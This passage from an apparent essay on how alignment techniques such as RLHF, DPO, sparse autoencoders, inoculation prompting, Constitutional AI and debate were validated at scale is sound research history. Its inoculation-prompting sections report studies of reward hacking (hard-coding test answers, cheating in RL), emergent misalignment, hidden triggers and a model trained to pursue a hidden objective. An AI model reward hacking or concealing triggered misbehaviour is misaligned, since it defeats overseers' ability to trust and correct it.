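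The researchers started with about the simplest intervention, a long prompt. Two of them wrote fourteen conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, and put these before whatever the user typed. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models clearly worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It also made replies to toxic text less toxic, an effect that grew much larger at around 12 billion parameters. But on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size, with no clear trend.

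Askell and colleagues also compared preference models with imitation of good examples. When answers ranged from worse to better, as summaries do, preference models were much better at telling them apart, and their advantage often grew with model size. When answers were either right or wrong, as with code that must pass tests, the two methods performed about equally. Anyone who tried preference learning only on right-or-wrong tasks could easily have decided that it wasn't worth the effort.

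*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then applied RLHF itself across the same range of sizes. Small models did considerably worse on standard language tests after training than before. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it did. The same happened with models that had first trained on code. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on smaller models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models".

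This is probably the best evidence from RLHF's history for the companies' argument about large models. A researcher with only small models in 2022 might reasonably have reported that RLHF makes a model more helpful but noticeably less capable, and many developers would not have pursued it further.

But the evidence is weaker than the footnote implies. Almost all the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was trained on little text like a small model's and may have given the small models a poor training signal. Bai and colleagues raise this possibility, and they also say that their multiple-choice format tends to help large models and hurt small ones, which can make a gradual improvement look sudden.

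On some of OpenAI's tests, the alignment tax grew with model size. RLHF without the pretraining data lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's SQuADv2 score by about 7 points, the 6-billion one's by 11 and the 175-billion one's by 21. On HellaSwag, which both companies used, Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model improved after RLHF, while OpenAI's 175-billion one fell by about 4 points until the researchers mixed in pretraining data. The two companies used different reward models and formats, and only OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning, so it's hard to say what caused the difference, but the alignment tax can't depend on size alone.

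The companies' results agree better on truthfulness. In Anthropic's experiments, RLHF improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the improvement grew with model size. OpenAI's larger models also became more truthful on the test, while its smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Since two groups using different methods found much the same pattern, the benefit seems real, and experiments on small models alone would have missed it.

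Bai and colleagues also offer a reason to trust small experiments more. They found that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and that the lines for different model sizes are close to parallel. They conjecture that, if this holds generally, a researcher could train a small model, test a large one before training it, and estimate how well the large one will do. This is compatible with the warning in their footnote, because reward may be predictable from small models even if side effects are not.

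### Which kind of scale mattered?

"At scale" covers several differences between InstructGPT and the summarisers of 2020. InstructGPT's largest model was much bigger, and its tasks were of about ten kinds instead of one. Customers wrote most of the prompts, and the models went into a product.

Size explains the least about the headline result, because a 1.3-billion-parameter model was enough to beat GPT-3. OpenAI had already used RLHF on a model of that size for summaries, and in 2019 it had released a slightly larger one, the full GPT-2, for anyone to download. Outsiders could not have applied RLHF to GPT-3, but they could have queried it to compare it with their own model. The large InstructGPT model revealed other things that did not make the work famous but are useful to anyone planning to use RLHF on something bigger. Performance on reading comprehension dropped much more at that size,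 and a reward model proved able to train a system about thirty times its own size.

InstructGPT broke new ground mainly by covering a wide range of tasks and using real prompts. Nobody had previously shown that one reward model could cover stories, advice, translation and customer service, or that 40 contractors could supply judgements consistent enough to train it. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The largest model also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, though over 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and very little of it was code. The paper gives only selected examples of this and no measurements.

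Anthropic's work suggests that the discovery did not depend on having a product, or at least not entirely, although InstructGPT's prompts came from one. Anthropic had nothing on sale in early 2022. Its prompts came from crowdworkers, who talked to the models about whatever they liked and picked the better of two replies at each turn. About 20 of them produced most of the data. RLHF still produced a general assistant that crowdworkers clearly preferred to the version before RLHF. They also preferred its answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues caution against reading much into that figure.

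A developer could learn that RLHF works on open-ended conversation without having any customers, but crowdworkers could not supply the mix of requests that customers actually make. OpenAI learned that mix from its beta, which depended indirectly on GPT-3, since customers presumably came because it was among the best models they could use. Having users is still different from training, fine-tuning or querying a frontier model, because a company with a mediocre model could get users through a popular website, and a laboratory with an excellent model would have none without a product.

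The customers were also an unusual sample. For most of the project, people got access to OpenAI's service through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, and the prompts came from the test page, not from finished applications. Ouyang and colleagues say that these people do not represent everyone who uses or is affected by language models. The customers' prompts were still a far better sample of real use than Reddit posts to be summarized.

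### A cheap validation, for those with the weights

Ouyang and colleagues report training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a million billion operations per second.

| Training run, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
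| RLHF with pretraining data | 60 | 1.6% |

Pretraining GPT-3 once took about sixty times as much compute as the RLHF run. This comparison leaves out the contractors' wages and the failed experiments, though Ouyang and colleagues say that even with these the total was a fraction of GPT-3's cost. The RLHF run took 60 petaflop/s-days, which would keep a hundred graphics cards busy for six days if each managed 100 trillion operations per second in practice. That is a lot for a university but not impossible.

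The main barrier to validating RLHF on GPT-3 was therefore access to the model's weights (its parameters), which OpenAI did not release, rather than computing power. If OpenAI had let an outside group train the model by reinforcement learning, that group could have run the central experiment for a small fraction of what GPT-3 had cost to build, provided it could find the prompts and pay the labellers. The experiment still depended on pretraining GPT-3, but OpenAI had done that in 2020 for reasons other than testing RLHF.

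Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF did more for helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in model size. They therefore suggest that, for the kinds of task their customers had, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment at the time than training larger ones.

### RLHF in the recipes of 2026

RLHF is now one stage among several, and developers increasingly reserve it for tasks that a program can't check. For tasks that a program can check, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the program assigns the reward by testing whether the mathematical answer matches or the code runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, advises making a task verifiable wherever possible. A program takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same result, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the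 model in training can find. The guide reserves learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness, which mostly can't be checked any other way.

Published recipes largely follow that division. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's reinforcement learning used only verifiable rewards because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training data. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system with both kinds of reward. For tasks without a checkable answer, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference. That model learned from pairs of responses with much the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used. The companies with the most capable models publish much less about their methods, so these recipes are only a partial guide to how those companies train theirs.

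The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) ends with RLHF, and its developers released the resulting model. They collected no new human judgements for this step. They took the rewards from an openly available 8-billion-parameter reward model and the prompts from conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had with its models for the 2022 paper.

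## Which other techniques were invented in one place and validated in another?

Many of the people who invented RLHF also validated it, so it is an awkward example for comparing inventors with validators. Some newer techniques have passed between less closely connected groups, and much faster.

### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), from a group at Stanford University, showed that a language model can learn from people's comparisons of answers without the reinforcement learning used in RLHF. The method trains the model in one stage that resembles supervised fine-tuning. RLHF trains the model against a reward model, which is often unstable and requires the model to keep generating new answers.

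Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the quantity that RLHF maximises, the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Researchers already knew which policy does best on that quantity:

π(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

In this equation, y is an answer to some prompt and r(y) is its reward. π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives that answer, and ρ(y) is the probability that the original model gives it. β sets the strength of the penalty, as before. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because that would mean scoring every possible answer.

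Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / ρ(y)) + β × log Z

Bradley and Terry's formula needs only the gap between the scores of two answers. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z is the same for both and cancels. That leaves a training loss that contains only probabilities, which language models calculate anyway:

loss = −log σ( β × log(π(A) / ρ(A)) − β × log(π(B) / ρ(B)) )

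A is the answer people preferred, B is the one they rejected, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns a gap in scores into a probability. There is no separate reward model because the rewards are computed from the policy itself. An answer's implied reward is how much more likely the answer has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes A ten times as likely as it was and B a tenth as likely. A's implied reward is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23, and B's is −0.23. The gap of 0.46 corresponds to a 61% chance that people prefer A, and the loss falls to 0.49. If training had moved the two answers the other way, the loss would have risen to 0.95. Each training step raises the probability of A and lowers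 that of B, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Without that weighting, training can make the model degenerate.

The first DPO experiments used models well below the frontier of 2023. The largest was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the team trained to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in most versions of RLHF. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The comparison on dialogue was weaker because the only RLHF model the team could find did no better than a model without RLHF. The team instead compared DPO with a substitute that generated 128 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

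A group at Stanford University invented DPO without training or inspecting a frontier model. But the Reddit comparisons came from Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, the dialogues came from Anthropic, and GPT-4 did most of the judging. The group's access to frontier models was limited to querying one, but it also had data that frontier companies had paid people to produce.

### From 6 billion parameters to 405 billion

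Rafailov and colleagues left much larger models to future work, and others took that up within six months. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied DPO to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had released for download. They called the resulting model, Tülu 2, the first stable demonstration of DPO at that size. They worked at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and none of them had co-written the Stanford paper.

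They took their training settings from Zephyr-Beta, a project that had used DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, and were surprised that the same settings worked at every size they tried. The largest run took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's specialised chips, which is well beyond the reach of most university groups but a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to pretrain a model of this size.

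The scores below compare each model before and after DPO. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 picks the model's answer to an open-ended request over a fixed reference answer. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

| Parameters | AlpacaEval | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 → 85.1 | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| 13 billion | 78.9 → 89.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 |
| 70 billion | 86.6 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

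The benefit on AlpacaEval appeared at every size, so the small experiments had predicted it well. They would have been a poor guide to the loss on TydiQA, which was slight at 7 billion parameters and severe at 70 billion. Ivison and colleagues wrote in their introduction that DPO improves open-ended answers "without degrading model capabilities". That is roughly true of most of their tests but plainly false of this one. (The preference data may be to blame, since it was overwhelmingly English, but that doesn't explain why the loss was so much worse in larger models.)

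Tülu 2 roughly matched an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and was clearly behind GPT-4, so it doesn't quite count as validation at scale. Llama 3, which Meta released in July 2024, is a better example. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and performed close to the best models of the time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, particularly at following instructions. The paper gives this comparison only one sentence, so readers can't check the size of the advantage.

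Meta's researchers had to fix two problems with DPO. The markers that begin and end a message appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time. The models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta removed the markers from the loss. DPO can also lower the probability of both answers, as long as it lowers the rejected one more, so Meta added a small term that rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability.

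DPO is famous for making the reward model unnecessary, but in its best-known success, Meta still trained one for a different purpose. In each of six rounds of training, the language model typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt, and Meta used the reward model to pick the best one for supervised fine-tuning, which came before DPO.

A university invented DPO, the non-profit Allen Institute made it work on a fairly large model, and Meta validated it near the frontier. Meta then released Llama 3's parameters, so others could repeat the work at full size. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's next project, includes a version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama trained with DPO. Validation at scale therefore doesn't have to come from a company that keeps its models to itself.

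DPO was central only briefly. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe it as a standard stage in the open recipes of 2024. In their account, large-scale reinforcement learning took over as the main driver with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and by 2026 many developers were training several specialist models and merging them into one. They still list DPO in Olmo 3, an Allen Institute model from late 2025. They also write that closed developers were using many stages of RLHF in 2024, so the companies with the most capable models may never have depended much on DPO. Adoption by those companies alone seems a poor test of whether DPO was validated, since Meta used it to train Llama 3.

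### Sparse autoencoders

With DPO, it was at least clear what success would look like, because people or GPT-4 could compare the answers. Sparse autoencoders have been harder to judge. They are a tool for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. At each step a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number on the list rarely means much, since it helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to rewrite the list as a combination of a few recognisable ingredients, called features:

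z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The list h holds the activations, and z holds the features, which usually far outnumber the activations. ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations from the features. Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and f is a simple function that can set features to zero. In the standard version, training lowers the sum of two penalties. One is the squared difference between h and ĥ, which keeps the reconstruction accurate. The other is proportional to the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most features to zero. For example, a thousand activations might produce thirty active features out of sixteen thousand.

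No human labels are involved, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this: collecting the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, or changing the feature and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

Like preference learning, sparse autoencoders have a longer history than their fame suggests. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for using them to discover unknowns, describes early work on images by Coates and Ng in 2011 and by others, where the features were things like edges. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the start-up Conjecture, proposed using the method on language models and tested it on artificial data.

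In autumn 2023, two groups showed that sparse autoencoders worked on real language models. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, most of them outside the large companies, used models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that the resulting features were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. A few weeks later, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They used a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found many features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences.

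Anthropic then tried the method on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from one of the model's layers. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature enough, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge. Other features seemed to correspond to insecure code, flattery and deception. The next month, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which described an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4.

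These runs showed that a large model's features could be readable, which had been uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues had written that their method used "orders of magnitude less compute" than training the original models, and they hoped it might lead to a complete list of a model's features, which could help guarantee against dangerous behaviour. But Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete list for Claude, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. About 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder never became active. At OpenAI, replacing GPT-4's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction made it perform like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

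### Large, but useful?

Neither company had yet compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler tool on a practical task. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on more than a hundred classification problems, each of which involved telling from a model's activations whether a text had some property, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary methods. In March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, were better at detecting requests with harmful intent, including in unfamiliar settings. The team decided to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Both groups used models from Google's openly available Gemma family, which are far smaller than GPT-4.

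The doubts came from work on smaller models, after the method had already run on large ones. A linear probe works better than the method for detecting a property you can already name, and discovering this didn't require Claude or GPT-4. A university group could have run that comparison in 2023, before Anthropic or OpenAI spent money on millions of features.

Defenders reply that these tests chose the wrong job. If you know what you're looking for and have labelled examples, you can train a probe for it, whereas sparse autoencoders may show you something you hadn't thought to look for. There is some evidence for this. In another experiment in March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded, some of them with the help of sparse autoencoders. But those teams also had the training data, which gave them other ways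 to find the answer, so it's hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed. (The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed.)

The 2024 runs only partly validated the technique at scale, because they used models near the frontier but mostly didn't test it on tasks people care about. Anthropic did scale sparse autoencoders to Claude, but that was an engineering achievement and leaves open whether the technique makes anyone safer. Credit for the idea doesn't depend on the answer, because Cunningham, Bricken and their colleagues had already shown that the features were interpretable, as they set out to do.

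### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the newest of these techniques, a developer whose training data is full of bad behaviour adds an instruction to the data that asks for that behaviour. The developer removes the instruction after training, and the model then misbehaves much less than it would have if it had been trained without the instruction.

The likely reason is that training changes a model less when the prompt already makes the data probable. A model that normally answers in English assigns Spanish answers a low probability, so training on them makes it more inclined to write Spanish everywhere. If the prompt says "You always speak in Spanish", the same answers are already probable, so there is much less pressure for any general change.

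Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction to write in Spanish, the finished model almost never wrote Spanish, though it still often used capitals. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour on three datasets, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour. A control prompt with very similar wording but no mention of the fault in the code did not help.

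A second group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), published the same idea in the same month under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They used small open models, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. This is a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every training example hard-coded the answer.

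They also found that picking the prompt that best produces the bad behaviour before training is a useful rule of thumb. In four cases, how strongly a prompt produced the behaviour before training correlated with how well it worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The rule failed in a fifth case because the untrained model ignored all the prompts. The method could also be sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

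### Who proposed it

Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that they discovered Tan's group was testing the same idea and that Daniel Tan suggested the name. Each paper describes the other as concurrent, and there's no reason to doubt it. But the effect had appeared earlier in 2025, in the research that introduced emergent misalignment, which Tan co-wrote. There, requesting insecure code for educational purposes largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. The researchers used this as a comparison to show that the intention behind the code mattered, and did not present it as a technique. It counts as the first statement of the idea only if someone can state an idea without noticing its use.

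Tan's group was more independent of Anthropic, which later validated the method, than Wichers's group was. Most of Tan's colleagues were at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research non-profit, and others came from University College London, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Open Philanthropy, Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation supported their work. Wichers's group included people from Anthropic, its fellowship programme, MATS (a training programme for safety researchers) and the non-profit Redwood Research. Samuel Marks of Anthropic advised Wichers's group, and Tan's group also thanked him for feedback. Open Philanthropy has also funded Redwood and MATS. Both groups belonged to one fairly small community, in which an idea could reach a frontier developer through conversation.

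Tan's group ran most of its main experiments on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released only six months earlier. OpenAI lets paying customers fine-tune some of its models on their own data without seeing the parameters, so outsiders could buy one of the stronger kinds of frontier access. The first demonstration of inoculation therefore used a model already close to the frontier in size, but the tasks, such as writing only in capitals, were far from ones people care about.

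### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Both groups had tested the method only in supervised fine-tuning and named reinforcement learning as an open question. Supervised fine-tuning uses fixed examples, so an extra instruction changes only what the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own examples, so an instruction to cheat will produce more cheating to learn from, and it was not obvious that the method would still work.

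Anthropic reported a test the following month in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. They let a model learn to cheat in reinforcement learning environments like those the company uses for its real models. Without inoculation, learning to cheat led to wider misalignment. When the model was told in the prompt that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but the wider misalignment largely did not appear. Wichers and colleagues had aimed for a different kind of success, which was to stop the model from learning to cheat.

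Anthropic then put the method to use. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own reports describe it as part of high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Few, if any, alignment techniques have reached deployment faster. Deployment doesn't show how much the technique helped, though, because a backup measure may never have been needed.

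Work from 2026 is less encouraging about whether the result holds elsewhere. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a clear success with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which cheated nearly all the time during training but almost never once the inoculation prompt was removed. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) finds that, on different coding tasks, inoculation suppressed reward hacking in reinforcement learning "only partially and inconsistently". The rate of cheating ranged from 23% to 45% depending on the test system prompt, with large margins of error. Africa and Holmes cite a study by Wong and colleagues that also found only partial protection.

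In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied Anthropic's subject at the UK AI Security Institute and released their code, data and trained models. The release matters because outsiders can't rerun an experiment in Anthropic's production environments, however good their access to its models.

There are also doubts about what inoculation does to a model. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some later prompts could bring the bad behaviour back fairly easily. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more broadly that common fixes can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. Africa and Holmes report that a prompt can trigger the bad behaviour just by resembling the inoculation prompt in form, even if it means the opposite. They also mention an analysis by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, which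 attributes part of the benefit to training under a fixed prompt, whatever it says. Riché and Warncke both co-wrote Tan's paper, so the inventors were correcting their own result. Their analysis is somewhat at odds with the control prompt in that paper, though both findings could hold if a fixed prompt explains only part of the effect.

Others have tried to repair the method. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds examples without the bad behaviour under other prompts, some neutral or irrelevant and some asking for the opposite behaviour. This should tie the bad behaviour more narrowly to the inoculation prompt, but a user who types that prompt can still trigger it. In Africa and Holmes's experiments, using the prompt made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned in the settings where the test was informative.

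Holmes and Africa, another of Tan's co-authors, replaced the English instruction with an invented word. They taught the model the word's meaning, trained with it as the inoculation prompt, and then deleted it from the vocabulary so that no user could type it. On three models of about 30 billion parameters, typing the old English instruction then produced at most 8% misaligned answers in the same settings. The method failed on flattery and harassment. An attacker with the model's parameters could also recover much of the bad behaviour on two of the three models, and the researchers conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. None of this work required a frontier model, and it probably reveals more about the limits of inoculation than the technique's use in Claude does.

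### Compared with RLHF

The techniques differ most obviously in how quickly they moved from small experiments to large models. RLHF took nearly five years to get from the backflipping robot to InstructGPT. DPO reached Llama 3 in fourteen months, sparse autoencoders reached Claude in about eight months, and inoculation prompting reached Anthropic's production environments in one month. Some of RLHF's delay was a wait for better language models, which already existed when the other techniques were proposed in 2023 and 2025, so validation alone doesn't account for the full five years.

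Of DPO, inoculation and sparse autoencoders, only DPO was clearly invented outside the organisations that scaled it up. No one who wrote the DPO paper worked on Tülu 2, whereas some of RLHF's inventors helped to validate RLHF. Researchers at the company that validated inoculation had advised one of the two groups that proposed it, and Anthropic was both an early demonstrator of sparse autoencoders and the first to use them at large scale.

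In every one of these histories, including RLHF's, later work found something that the first papers had missed, but often not by using a larger model. Larger models did reveal DPO's damage to multilingual answers and the cost of listing all of Claude's features. But a better comparison revealed the weakness of sparse autoencoders against linear probes, and trying more prompts revealed the hidden triggers left by inoculation. Anthropic's test of inoculation depended on realistic training environments, much as InstructGPT had depended on customers' requests.

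## When does a small experiment fail to show that a technique works?

Small tests can miss a technique's strengths as well as its weaknesses. OpenAI's unpromising first attempt at preference learning on language, in mid-2017, is an example. Paul Christiano built the prototype with help from Alec Radford, later the lead author of the first GPT papers. OpenAI did not scale it up, but two years later the same idea worked on GPT-2. The prototype was a false negative: a small test that fails a technique which works at scale. (A false positive is the reverse, a small test that passes a technique which then fails.)

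The prototype probably failed because of its language model. It used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the usual design before the Transformer, which every GPT model uses. LSTMs of that period wrote poor English. Preference learning mostly strengthens behaviour that a model already produces some of the time, so if every candidate summary is bad, there is little to learn from people's choices between them. A failure like this is better evidence about the model than about the technique, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2017.

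Christiano also misjudged how large a model the next methods would need. He expected debate, and related methods that split a hard question into easier ones, to start giving interesting results on models the size of Curie, the second-largest GPT-3 model, which outsiders put at about 6.7 billion parameters. He later estimated that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. If he meant parameters, the threshold would be near 670 billion, almost four times the size of the full GPT-3. He thought this was the best argument against the value of his early work. Most of the methods meant to follow RLHF did badly on GPT-3 and began to work later, so researchers could have waited for better models and spent the time on ideas that suited small models.

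### Feedback in words

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), from a group at New York University, is a cleaner example. It proposes replacing comparisons with written comments, which contain far more information than a choice between two answers. A person comments on a model's answer, the model writes several revisions, a program picks the one closest in meaning to the comment, and the model trains on that revision.

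This works only if a model can act on a comment, so the group tested that step separately. They gave models sentences containing up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific ones. An answer counted only if it matched the correct sentence exactly. OpenAI had not disclosed the models' sizes, so the parameter counts are outside estimates.

| Parameters | GPT-3, % correct | InstructGPT, % correct |
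|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

A researcher with only the two smaller models would have seen almost no effect and would probably have given up. The NYU group also trained the largest model on 100 written comments, and people preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 51% of the time, plus or minus five points. Training on InstructGPT's uncorrected first drafts gave 44%.

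The jump in the table partly reflects how answers were marked. Suppose a correct answer needs 20 words in a row to be right. A model that gets each word right 80% of the time will produce a correct answer about 1% of the time, while one that gets each word right 95% of the time will do so about 36% of the time. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the skill improves steadily. Partial credit might have shown that the small models were making progress, but they still would not have been good enough to use, so the group would still have needed a large model for the summaries.

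The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, using access and credits from its programme for academics.

### Does Constitutional AI need a large model?

In a 2023 statement, Anthropic said that Constitutional AI and debate can work only on large models. This is plausible because both methods require a model to judge or argue, which small models do badly. But people have since tried both on small models.

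Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests. It then criticises its answer in light of a written principle and rewrites it, usually several times. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produces a less harmful model. In the second stage, that model writes pairs of answers, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human judgements about harm in training the reward model, though people still compare answers for helpfulness. The rest is ordinary RLHF.

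Anthropic published the method in December 2022 with a main model of 52 billion parameters, but tested some of the steps at a range of sizes. In support of the claim about scale, larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest and harmless of two answers, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match a reward model trained on human judgements. However, the benefit of writing a criticism before the revision shrank with scale. It made small models' revisions less harmful than revising directly, but made little difference for large models.

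*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) reports a replication of the whole procedure on a much smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with DPO in place of reinforcement learning. The training cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers by about 41%, while a measure of helpfulness fell by about 10%. The final model also showed signs of collapse, in which a model gets worse by training on its own flawed writing. The paper concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. That seems too strong for a test of one model, especially since the reduction in harm was substantial.

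*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested only the self-criticism, on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training the researchers had removed. The two models built on Llama became much less harmful, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen improved less. All four are about the same size, so something other than size must explain the difference.

Small models can do a rough version of Constitutional AI. A researcher testing it on them would have found a real benefit and a side effect bad enough to discourage many people.

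What counts as a small model has also changed. In 2022 only a handful of organisations had a 52-billion-parameter model that could follow a written principle. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for GPT-3. Training it therefore took roughly twice as much computing power as training GPT-3. Even if Anthropic's claim was right for the models of 2022, researchers may not need today's frontier models.

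### Debate's uneven record

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that debate can lead the judge to the right answer on questions too hard for the judge alone.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018 and tested it without a language model. The judge was a small image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, it was right 89% of the time. The small-scale demonstration succeeded, but the game was very different from arguing in English about hard questions.

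The next results were discouraging, even though people wrote the arguments instead of small models. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues at New York University showed readers with too little time to finish a long text a case for the right answer and a case for a wrong one. These readers did no better than readers who saw no arguments. A second study that added a round of rebuttals also found no benefit. In 2023 another team at the university let human debaters argue at greater length while the judge questioned them. The judges could see only the passages of the text that the debaters quoted. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be lying. People are presumably better debaters than any model of 2022 was, so a bigger model would not have fixed the earlier failures, which came from the format of the debate or the choice of task.

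Debates between language models began to look useful in 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models brought human judges to 88% accuracy on a reading task, up from 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges, and got mixed results. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task, but debate clearly beat letting the judge answer unaided only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

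Also in 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to win debates against itself. This made the answers of the judge, a version of GPT-4, about four percentage points more accurate. The debater was close to the size that Christiano had originally expected to be enough, although it was a far better model than Curie. His estimate of the size needed was therefore far off for 2020 models but much closer for 2024 models.

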